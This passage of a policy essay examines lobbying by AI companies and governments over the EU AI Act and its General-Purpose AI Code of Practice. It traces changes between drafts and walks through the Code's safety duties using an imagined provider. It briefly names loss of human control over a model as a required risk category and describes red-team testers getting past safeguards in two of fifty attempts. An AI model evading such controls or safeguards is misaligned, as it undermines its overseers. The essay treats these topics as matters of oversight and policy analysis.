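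According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts*, OpenAI had encouraged the creation of this separate category, and its lobbying succeeded. The company did get the separate label, but the new duties were more than a formality, since Stanford researchers found that providers largely failed to meet them at the time.

### The final negotiations and the European start-ups

The three institutions then negotiated in private meetings known as trilogues. Documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government show companies suggesting changes word by word. Meta sent member states a 134-page table that set its own wording beside the versions of the Commission, Parliament and Council. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed disclosing copyrighted training material. Microsoft also wanted to exempt models that were not on the market and delete references to independent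 experts.

Big Tech companies did not always agree with each other. In October 2023, negotiators considered a stricter tier for very capable models, with regular checks by outside auditors. Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable models, in a paper dated four days before the plan became public. Google asked them to reject the tier.

The most effective opposition came from Europe. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in the spring of 2023, had 18 employees and 105 million euros in funding. Its co-founding adviser Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter from 150 European companies, which warned of disproportionate compliance costs and a widening productivity gap with the United States. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*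 reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer and put O in charge of EU relations, and that the German start-up Aleph Alpha pressured its own government.

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023) reported. Developers would publish model cards, documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, based on "best practices within the developers community". A European body could check the cards. Developers would face no penalties at first, and later only for repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Of the plans under discussion, this one came closest to making the companies' existing practices the standard.

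The three governments wanted the rules to cover small companies too. An earlier idea was to bind only the major providers, most of them American. The governments worried that customers would then trust smaller European developers less, according to The Decoder. This fits Crum's suggestion that regulation can benefit companies by making their products more credible.

Parliament refused to leave the matter to a code. One of its officials told Euractiv (2023) that the paper was "a declaration of war".

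An article in Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes the three-country paper to pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The timing supports this, since France had proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, before Mistral existed. But France was chairing the Council at the time, and the chair is supposed to broker agreement, so the 2022 text may not have reflected France's own wishes. ChatGPT had also made AI a more urgent matter of industrial policy. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, wanted to regulate only applications so that Germany could "play in the top AI league worldwide", so he probably needed little persuading from the companies.

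The start-ups' campaign complicates the warning about Big Tech. Oleart and Flores Moleón mention Mistral only as one of the "other relevant companies" in a market dominated by US firms. That describes the market well enough, but in these negotiations Mistral, with 18 employees, had the support of a government that saw it as a national champion, and Google did not. The interests of the start-ups and Big Tech also overlapped. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was a major investor in Mistral, and in February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which Jacobin (2024) presented as the end of the "David-versus-Goliath story". A partnership that followed the deal does not show that Microsoft was behind the campaign, and Mistral had its own reasons to fear compliance costs.

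### What companies got in December 2023

Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. The table compares the main requests with the final Act.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves | Google, Microsoft, France, Germany, Italy | Refused: models have their own chapter |
| No automatic high-risk label | Google, OpenAI | Granted |
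| No special tier for the most capable models | Google | Refused: models with systemic risk have extra duties |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Partly granted: risk duties cover only that tier, but documentation and copyright duties go further |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Refused: providers must publish a summary of training content |
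| No compulsory role for independent experts | Microsoft | Largely granted: providers evaluate their own models, though the Commission can also do so |
| Energy efficiency in place of environmental impact | Microsoft | Largely granted: providers document energy use |
| No penalties at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly granted: fines became possible a year after the duties applied |

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with Big Tech, had "successfully captured the policy-making process". In a statement with two other lobby watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) added that the rules largely exempted general-purpose AI. The documents the group has published are the best available evidence of what companies asked for, but its summary of the result is too sweeping. The Act does cover general-purpose models, though outside its high-risk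 regime, and companies did not get their most persistent request, which was for no duties on models at all.

### Why a code of practice

The deal did not specify how a provider should carry out its duties, and Article 56 assigned that question to a code of practice. The talks were secret, so the reasons for this choice are partly inferred.

One argument for a code was the pace of change, since the EU can revise a code much faster than a law. General-purpose models were missing from the proposal in April 2021 but had become the main dispute by November 2023. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the German economy ministry, defended the three-country paper on similar grounds, saying the terrain "has not yet been defined".

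There were also no standards to refer to. In December 2022, the Commission had decided to rely on CEN and CENELEC for the Act's standards, before lawmakers had agreed on the requirements for general-purpose AI. The duties for these models would apply a year after the Act entered into force, which left little time to write standards for them. The EU had no authority with experience of supervising such models either. The AI Office was new, and the companies had most of the expertise.

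A code also made a compromise possible. Parliament got duties in the law, and the three governments got an instrument that superficially resembled the one they had proposed. Their code would have replaced legal duties, whereas a provider that rejects the Article 56 code must still obey the Act. But choosing a code postponed the argument over detail and moved it to a different forum. Parliament, which had pushed hardest for binding rules, has no vote on what a code contains.

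### Was this capture?

The expert group provides the clearest evidence of causation in this period. Its draft contained red lines, industry representatives objected, and the final version omitted them. But nonbinding guidelines are not regulation in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and the ban on social scoring shows that the deletion did not constrain lawmakers.

Whether the AI Act shifted in industry's favour depends on the baseline. It did not shift that way from the Commission's 2021 proposal, since the final law is much stricter on general-purpose AI. But it is weaker than Parliament's position of June 2023 in two important respects: most providers no longer have to show that they have examined their models' risks, and no provider has to bring in independent experts. Parliament's text is a reasonable baseline because elected members voted for it, but it was also an opening position in a negotiation,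 and Parliament would probably have conceded some of it even without lobbying.

The deletion of independent experts is the better candidate for capture. Microsoft asked for it in writing, the US government wanted experts to be only "sufficiently" independent, and the final text met the companies' wishes. But the negotiators left no public record of their reasons, so the cause is unproven. Companies also lost on the central question in both 2022 and 2023, so one success, or even several, falls short of the consistent or repeated diversion that the definition requires.

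The narrower scope of the risk duties, by contrast, did not favour the largest companies. The heaviest obligations covered Google and OpenAI but not providers of less capable models, including small European developers.

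## Writing the Code of Practice, September 2024 to July 2025

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice, three months before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. The AI Office had less than a year to find participants and draft the code. It asked participants to sign up by 25 August 2024 and ran a written consultation, which drew 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included academics and representatives of model providers, companies that build on those providers' models, and civil society groups.

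Four groups worked on the code. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern providers of general-purpose models generally. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and the way companies organise their risk management, but only for models that pose systemic risk. The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair the groups and write the text, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Its criteria included expertise and an absence of financial interests. In 2024 companies could comment on the text but did not write it, whereas in the 2018 expert group their representatives had seats and could threaten to walk out.

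The experts published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, just under four weeks over Christmas and New Year for the second, and 19 days for the third. The first two drafts drew 354 and 336 submissions. The third came about three weeks late. The Commission had planned it for the week of 17 February, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The experts then worked for almost four months without publishing another draft. They presented an overview of the final text to participants on 3 July, and the Commission published the text on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline.

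### Separate workshops for the companies

Providers also met separately with the experts, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that providers could discuss the code's content in workshops as well as in the working groups because they are its main addressees under Article 56. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to send high-level minutes to everyone in the wider process.

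Article 56 only partly supports this reasoning. It gives providers a stronger role, which permits closer contact with them but does not require meetings without critics. The usual practical case for co-regulation also applied to the workshops, but no outside researcher was present to disagree if a company told the experts that a test was impossible.

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence on politics, published an investigation of the drafting process. *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobbying papers, including confidential ones that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states. It argues for a stricter Code. Readers can easily check its claims about the text against the drafts, but its claims about what happened in meetings depend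 more on the groups' sources.

Fifteen US companies were reportedly invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of the total, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. European developers such as Mistral were also on the reported list. About 350 other organisations had to rely on the working groups and large plenary meetings. There, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or write comments. Sources told the investigators that the promised minutes of the provider workshops never reached the other participants.

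Civil society groups had asked for a workshop of their own and got one only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said officials told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. The short deadlines were also harder on many civil society groups, which had one or two people following the entire process. The European Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, about a "rushed procedure". Its secretary general, Nicole Pfister Fetz, could not get a full list of participants and wrote down names from the screen to find possible allies.

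Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, objecting that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true of the number of organisations, but Google did not need a majority, because it had direct access to the drafters and nobody could speak in the meetings where developers were outnumbered.

The investigation also questioned the AI Office's use of contractors to support the drafting. The contractors were a consortium of Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS). Wavestone, a French consultancy, had worked with Microsoft and Google Cloud and won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working for the AI Office. Accenture, a partner of several model providers, had bought Intellera. CEPS, a think tank, counted Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying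 members. According to insiders, the consortium prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, which would have given it some influence over what the experts read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but may be a political problem. Their report does not identify any comment that the consultants left out or distorted.

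The Commission rejected the main charge. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second statement is hard to reconcile with the Commission's announcement of workshops for providers. The Commission had given a better defence in October, when it said that the law treats providers differently.

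In the drafts, which predate the investigation, the chairs and vice-chairs described themselves as independent and said they were trying to make the process as transparent as possible. They added notes to the second and third drafts explaining what they had changed and often which kind of participant had asked for it. The notes do not name companies, but readers can use them with the leaked lobbying papers to trace individual provisions.

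### What changed between the drafts

The table follows four provisions through the three drafts and the published Code.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every signatory must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | The same four |
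| Outside assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only for risks that may exceed those of existing models, or that the company lacks the expertise to assess | For all identified risks, unless a similarly safe model is already on the market | Outside evaluation kept, with similar exceptions |
| Training data from third parties | Reasonable copyright checks | Seek assurances, judge whether they are plausible and sample some data | Reasonable efforts to find out whether web crawlers obeyed opt-outs | No separate measure |
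| Output that infringes copyright | Reasonable measures to reduce the risk | Best efforts to stop the model memorising works | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of memorising | Proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it |

The clearest match between a company request and a change to the code is in the list of risks. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, manipulation and discrimination. The second draft merged automated AI research into loss of control but kept discrimination. Google and Microsoft then argued, in identical wording, that examining the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination should be optional. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of "other types of risk", which companies had to examine only under certain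 conditions, including that they could reasonably foresee the risk.

The experts gave a legal reason for the change. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they had focused the list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They considered some of the removed risks serious, but thought that other parts of the Act, or laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better. The Act does define systemic risk by reference to such capabilities, and much simpler models can also discriminate. But the same definition covers harm to fundamental rights. The Act's rules on high-risk systems also place most duties on the firm that builds a recruitment tool rather than on the developer of the underlying model, a division of responsibility Google had wanted since 2022.

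Corporate Europe Observatory quotes van der Geest as saying that the second draft made risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment optional. The first draft had been no stricter. It said that signatories "may" identify further risks of this kind, whereas the second draft committed them to considering several. The weakening came in the third draft, and it went beyond discrimination. The second draft had given large-scale election interference as an example of harmful manipulation. The third draft defined manipulation mainly as distorting individuals' decisions, and moved risks to democratic processes to the secondary list. It also broadened some safety risks, for instance by covering accidents with dangerous materials as well as attacks.

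On discrimination, Google and Microsoft, two of the largest companies, asked in writing for a change to an earlier text, and the later text gave them what they wanted. This evidence comes closer to meeting the test for capture than anything in the August 2026 study by Oleart and Flores Moleón. It does not prove that the request caused the change, since independent lawyers could have reached the same reading of the Act. The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated their position or drew on a common text, but not how much weight the experts gave their request.

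#### External assessment

As Microsoft had wanted in 2023, the Act did not require providers to have independent experts assess their models. The first draft of the Code reintroduced outside assessment by asking signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model.

The explanatory notes in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) record the dispute that followed. Some participants wanted stricter requirements, while others thought outside assessment should be entirely voluntary. Providers in particular warned that there were too few qualified assessors and that the measure could become a system of prior approval. In response, the experts required outside assessment only when a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond existing models, or lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. A company that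 failed to find a qualified assessor could rely on its own assessment if it explained why.

The third draft again called for outside assessment of every identified systemic risk by default. It still exempted models similar to ones already on the market, but set conditions for claiming similarity. For example, the new model could not score higher on the relevant tests or have additional capabilities. A company that found no assessor now had to account for the resulting uncertainty when deciding whether the model was safe enough. Companies also had to give outside researchers free access to models for some safety work after release, including versions without certain safeguards.

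Providers won some concessions. The requirement would start only in November 2025, and they could reject an assessor who refused to protect confidential information. But they did not get a voluntary system. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, had argued that mandatory third-party assessments contradicted the Act. Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* reported that industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external assessment after the third draft. The Code therefore restored part of what the law had left out on a subject where Microsoft had succeeded in 2023. However, its exceptions are wide enough that many models may never need an outside assessor.

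#### Copyright

BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter of the Code. A person at a non-profit organisation told the investigators that companies had resisted the copyright measures far more than they resisted external evaluation. Much of the dispute was about datasets that developers obtain from others, which may contain pirated books or articles from publishers that had reserved their rights. Developers may not have asked whether the datasets contained such material.

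The second draft was the strictest on this point. Companies would obtain assurances about a dataset's legality, consider whether they were plausible, and examine random samples if they were insufficient. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Under the third draft, companies would only make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the material had obeyed robots.txt, a file that sets out what automated visitors to a website may copy. The final Code has no separate measure on such datasets, so companies have even less to do than under the first draft.

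The paper in the German register called for copyright checks to be subject to "reasonable efforts", and those words appear in the third draft. This is weaker evidence that the paper influenced the draft than it may seem, because the second draft had already referred to "reasonable and proportionate efforts". The more important change is that companies no longer had to look at the data, only to ask how somebody had collected it.

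Corporate Europe Observatory also overstates one change. The third draft kept the prohibition on copyright-infringing uses of a model, which companies were to include in their terms of use, and exempted only free and open-source models. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that this prohibition became a promise to make "reasonable efforts", but that promise replaced a different commitment, to make best efforts to prevent a model from memorising works so closely that it reproduces them. The final Code strengthened this part by requiring technical safeguards.

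The complaints procedure became stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The first draft encouraged companies to accept complaints from authors and publishers. The second made this a commitment for all but small and medium-sized companies, and the third removed that exemption. But while the second draft covered complaints about the unauthorised use of particular works, the third covered complaints about breaches of the Code's copyright section. Authors also failed to get what they most wanted, a list of every work used in training. Nina George of the European Writers' Council pointed out that without one, they cannot tell whether a developer has respected their opt-out.

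#### Reporting and paperwork

The best evidence for why provisions changed concerns the less prominent ones. The second draft required companies to check every six months whether their safety framework was still adequate and, once a model had been on the market for six months, to assess whether it had complied with the framework. According to the notes in the third draft, many participants, "in particular providers", complained that this would create too much paperwork. The experts wrote that they had removed the compliance check and simplified the rest to address these concerns. They also dropped the performance indicators for measuring whether companies kept their commitments. The paper in the German register had called these indicators a distraction from safety.

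Here the drafters themselves confirm that companies' objections led to a change, but it is less clear whether the public lost anything. A check after a significant change in risk could be more useful than one on a fixed date, provided the company notices the change in risk and acts on it. The case for the new publication rule is weaker. Earlier drafts required companies to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive parts removed. The third draft required this only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, although the drafters acknowledge in its notes that publication was already common practice in the industry.

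Other changes made reporting stricter. Under the second draft, companies would report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the records for at least 12 months. The third draft set deadlines, the shortest being two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and extended the record-keeping period to 36 months. According to the notes, participants had asked for clearer deadlines and longer retention.

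### Pressure from outside the process

Companies and governments also put pressure on the Commission directly. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened innovation. Its chief lobbyist said in February 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. About a week later, at an international AI summit in Paris, Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft came out a month later, with lighter reporting and copyright rules. The timing suggests that political pressure may have reached the experts through the Commission, although they were formally independent of it and gave their own reasons for the changes.

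The US government also objected. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" the technology, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that the Code was too burdensome and pressed it to pause implementation of the AI Act. The Commission confirmed receiving the letter. Because the letter came after the third draft, it could have affected only the final version, not the third draft's changes to the provisions on discrimination and copyright.

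European companies joined the opposition in the last days of the process. Thirty-three start-up founders and investors published a letter on 30 June calling the Code "incomplete". On 3 July the chief executives of 46 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the Act's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025) pointed out that one of them, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. The experts presented the final text on 3 July too, so the chief executives' letter came too late to influence the drafting. The Commission published the Code a week later, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August.

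Critics on the other side also struggled to get what they wanted. Civil society organisations wrote to Virkkunen, protesting that measures against violations of fundamental rights and privacy, and against child sexual abuse material, had become voluntary. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" about the treatment of fundamental rights. Reporters Without Borders left the process, while other groups stayed, fearing the Code would be even weaker without them. The final text still left discrimination off the list of risks that every company must assess, though it required companies to look for other risks to fundamental rights.

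The most serious allegation is that, in the months after the third draft, the Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, who works on AI policy at the non-profit The Future Society, made this claim in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They do not name the companies or cite documents, so the claim needs confirmation. If it is true, it matters more than the provider workshops, because other participants could not object to changes they had not seen.

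### Privileged access or an unusually open process?

The drafting was more open than the secret negotiations on the Act itself. Anyone could read three successive versions of the Code, and the later ones came with explanations of what had changed. The drafters were experts without financial interests, and they sometimes took positions that companies disliked, most clearly on external assessment. Meta's later refusal to sign also counts against the idea that companies simply wrote their own rules.

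However, companies' complaints are an unreliable guide to how much influence they had. A company that expects further concessions has good reason to call a draft unworkable, even if it has already won most of what it wanted. This tactic was more effective because the Code was voluntary, and officials who wanted it to succeed needed the largest providers to sign. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without their signatures the exercise would be "a joke". Nemitz and Oueslati argue that the Commission had less to fear than it thought, since the Act would still bind a company that refused to sign.

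Caroli and Uuk report that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, acknowledged in early 2025 that the Code largely matched the industry's best practices. They cite this as proof that companies could comply, but it also fits Oleart and Flores Moleón's argument that the EU let companies define what responsible development means. Even if the Code simply made existing best practice the standard, that can still constrain companies that fall short of it. The Code's requirements for outside assessment and incident reporting also asked for more than a general promise to act responsibly.

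The evidence for dilution is therefore strongest on discrimination, training data and reporting, where companies got lighter rules. They failed to make external assessment voluntary. The workshops gave companies an advantage over other participants, but the requests that best match the changes come from papers sent to governments, which could have been sent even if the AI Office had held no workshops.

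## What the final Code asks of companies, and who signed it

The published Code has three chapters, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Any provider of a general-purpose model can use the first two, while the third is meant for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists one commitment each for transparency and copyright, and ten for safety and security.

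The transparency chapter covers the Act's documentation duties, and the European Commission supplies a form to fulfil them. A national authority checking a recruitment tool built on another company's model must request these documents through the AI Office, and can do so only when its work strictly requires them.

Under the copyright chapter, a signatory carries out the copyright policy that the Act requires, using up-to-date technology to recognise when rightholders have reserved their works. It must also publish information about its web crawlers and let affected rightholders receive automatic notices when that information changes, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Where the chapter calls for proportionate measures, small companies are expected to do less, according to the opening provisions (European Commission, 2025). Copyright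 law continues to apply in full, so following the chapter does not settle whether a company trained its model lawfully, and an author could still sue a signatory that had kept every promise in the Code.

### An imagined model, from framework to release

Suppose a company called Corvane has signed the whole Code and is training its most capable model yet. The training will take more than 10^25 operations, so Corvane notifies the Commission. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out what Corvane must do next.

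Corvane has four weeks from the notification to confirm its safety and security framework, and must do so at least two weeks before release. This takes only the approvals required by its own procedures. Corvane then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. In the framework, Corvane explains when engineers will run quick tests during training, which risk levels it distinguishes, what safeguards each level requires and who in the company is responsible. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, which gives officials some warning.

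Corvane then identifies the risks. The Code fixes four that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Corvane must also look for other risks, drawing on examples such as discrimination, threats to privacy, environmental damage and the concentration of power. It decides which could be systemic, but must tell the AI Office how it decided.

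For cyberattacks, Corvane's staff might write a scenario in which criminals use the model to break into hospital networks. The staff gather information about past incidents, then test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The evaluators need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and they must draw out as much of its capability as the criminals could. Some of the testing must be open-ended, in case the model has abilities nobody thought to look for. The Code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Corvane then estimates the probability and severity of harm, though it may express the result as a word such as "moderate" rather than a number.

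Next, Corvane compares the results with its risk tiers. For the four fixed risks, these tiers must be measurable, describe what a model can do and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Corvane's lowest tier for cyberattacks might cover models that can carry out known attacks on outdated software. The middle tier might cover models that can find an unknown flaw and use it to enter an ordinary company's network, and the top tier might cover those that can do the same to a well-defended power grid. In this example, the new model reaches the middle tier, where the framework allows release only with strong safeguards. Corvane's testers try to get past the safeguards and succeed in two of fifty attempts.

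Corvane decides whether two in fifty is acceptable, because the Code gives no figure. It must justify its criteria and include a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and attackers can find new ways around safeguards. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back or restrict the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. Suppose it limits the most powerful version to vetted customers, tests again and decides to go ahead. Another company with the same results could have cancelled the release, or released the first version, and defended either choice under its own criteria.

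By the time it releases the model, Corvane must give the AI Office a model report. The report explains why Corvane considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It includes all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples help officials judge whether, for example, a failed hacking attempt reflects a weak model or a badly designed test, and officials can ask for more samples. The report also covers the known limits of the safeguards and Corvane's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

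If the AI Office believes Corvane is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report with its main reasons and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Millions of people could be using the model by then. The public may see much less than the AI Office, because the final Code kept the third draft's looser rule on publication.

### When outsiders must test the model

For each systemic risk, Corvane must have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to running its own tests, unless one of two exceptions applies. Evaluators qualify if they know the field of risk well, have experience testing models, protect their information properly and agree to keep confidential any commercial secrets they need to see. They must be independent of Corvane in their finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions. Corvane must give them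 adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test runs without their express permission.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment, with its report in the AI Office's hands. Corvane must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if Corvane developed it, and must have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

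- Corvane foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- Corvane knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

This exception suits companies that release a family of models. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* gave the example of Anthropic, which could show that its largest model, Opus, is safe and then rely on that result for Sonnet and Haiku. That seems sensible, since evaluators are scarce and would otherwise have to test the same abilities three times. The clause about older models is harder to defend, because a model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment. Corvane could not use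 the exception for its new model, which is more capable than its predecessors.

Corvane could, however, use the other exception, which is for companies that fail to find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify any evaluators it identifies. If it still appoints nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, though it again decides how much to allow. The fewer qualified evaluators there are, the more often companies can use this exception.

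After release, Corvane must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It must publish the criteria it uses to choose them. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on security and disclosure, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Without these protections, researchers who depend on a company for access would have reason to keep quiet about what they found.

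### Monitoring and incidents

Once the model is on the market, Corvane monitors how people use it, for example through user feedback, misuse reports and privacy-protecting analysis of usage data. It must update the model report if something seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable, such as a new tool that makes the model better at hacking. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

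Corvane reviews the framework at least once a year, including whether its staff have followed it. This partly restores the compliance check that the third draft dropped. The Code requires Corvane to send the AI Office any new version of the framework that results, but not the review itself.

Now suppose criminals use the model in an attack that permanently disables part of a city's water supply. Corvane must report this to the AI Office within two days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Corvane must then update its report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep the records for at least five years,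 up from three in the third draft.

The table shows how far each step depends on the company.

| Step | Who decides | Who holds the evidence | What the AI Office can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Company, through its own approval procedure | Company and AI Office | The full text, and the reasons for any later change |
| Identifying risks | Code for four risks, company for the rest | Company | The company's description of how it chose |
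| Evaluation | Company, which also selects outside evaluators | Company and any outside evaluators | Test results, methods, sample outputs and available outside reports |
| Risk tiers and acceptance | Company | Company | The written justification and safety margin |
| Release | Company | Company, then AI Office | The model report, at release or shortly after |
| Monitoring | Company, within minimum intervals | Company, and researchers with access | Updated reports |
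| Incidents | Company judges whether its model was involved | Company, victims and other third parties | The company's reports, compared with other accounts |

Companies make most of the decisions and don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. This supports Oleart and Flores Moleón's idea of companies as co-stewards. However, companies must give their reasons in writing to an authority that can challenge them. Corvane cannot leave a worrying test result out of the report just because it considers the model safe overall. The AI Office's main disadvantage is that almost everything it reads comes from the company, so it can spot a bad argument more easily than a missing fact.

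### What signing is worth

In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. According to the Commission's FAQ, if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith and help it catch up.

Signatories can still face enforcement. A company could hold every meeting and file every report the Code calls for and still be found to have failed to reduce a systemic risk. The promise affects where officials look first, which is valuable to a company if the office has few staff.

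Focusing on adherence makes most sense where the Code is specific. Officials can easily check whether Corvane reported an incident within two days. But adherence to Commitment 4 mostly means that Corvane applied the risk criteria it wrote for itself, so officials who checked only that would be enforcing the company's own standard. They also need to assess whether the criteria were appropriate. The Code allows this, but it takes far more expertise.

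A provider that does not sign must explain its own method of complying to the AI Office, and the Commission suggests using a "gap analysis" comparing its measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns that such providers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because officials will know less about how they comply. The Code therefore influences even companies that reject it. Meta can design its own safety process, but officials will probably ask how it differs from the one in the Code, which Google and OpenAI signed.

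Signatories can withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and share any new text with the signatories "for their consideration", then invite them to sign again. A company that dislikes a stricter version can therefore decline to sign it, though it would lose the benefits of signing. This gives the largest providers some of the bargaining power they had during the original drafting.

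### Did the Code copy industry practice?

Companies had safety frameworks before the Code existed. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, a company first tried it that September, and sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025, twelve had done so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks and sets passages from the Code beside them.

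| Element | Companies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Bringing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

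The Code covers all of these subjects, so its basic design resembles what the industry was already doing. The counts do not show who influenced whom, because the December 2025 comparison includes policies that companies revised after the Code appeared, in some cases possibly to match it. METR's table also records only whether an element is present. For example, it counts xAI among the nine companies with capability thresholds, but xAI had removed specific thresholds from its draft policy before publishing the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

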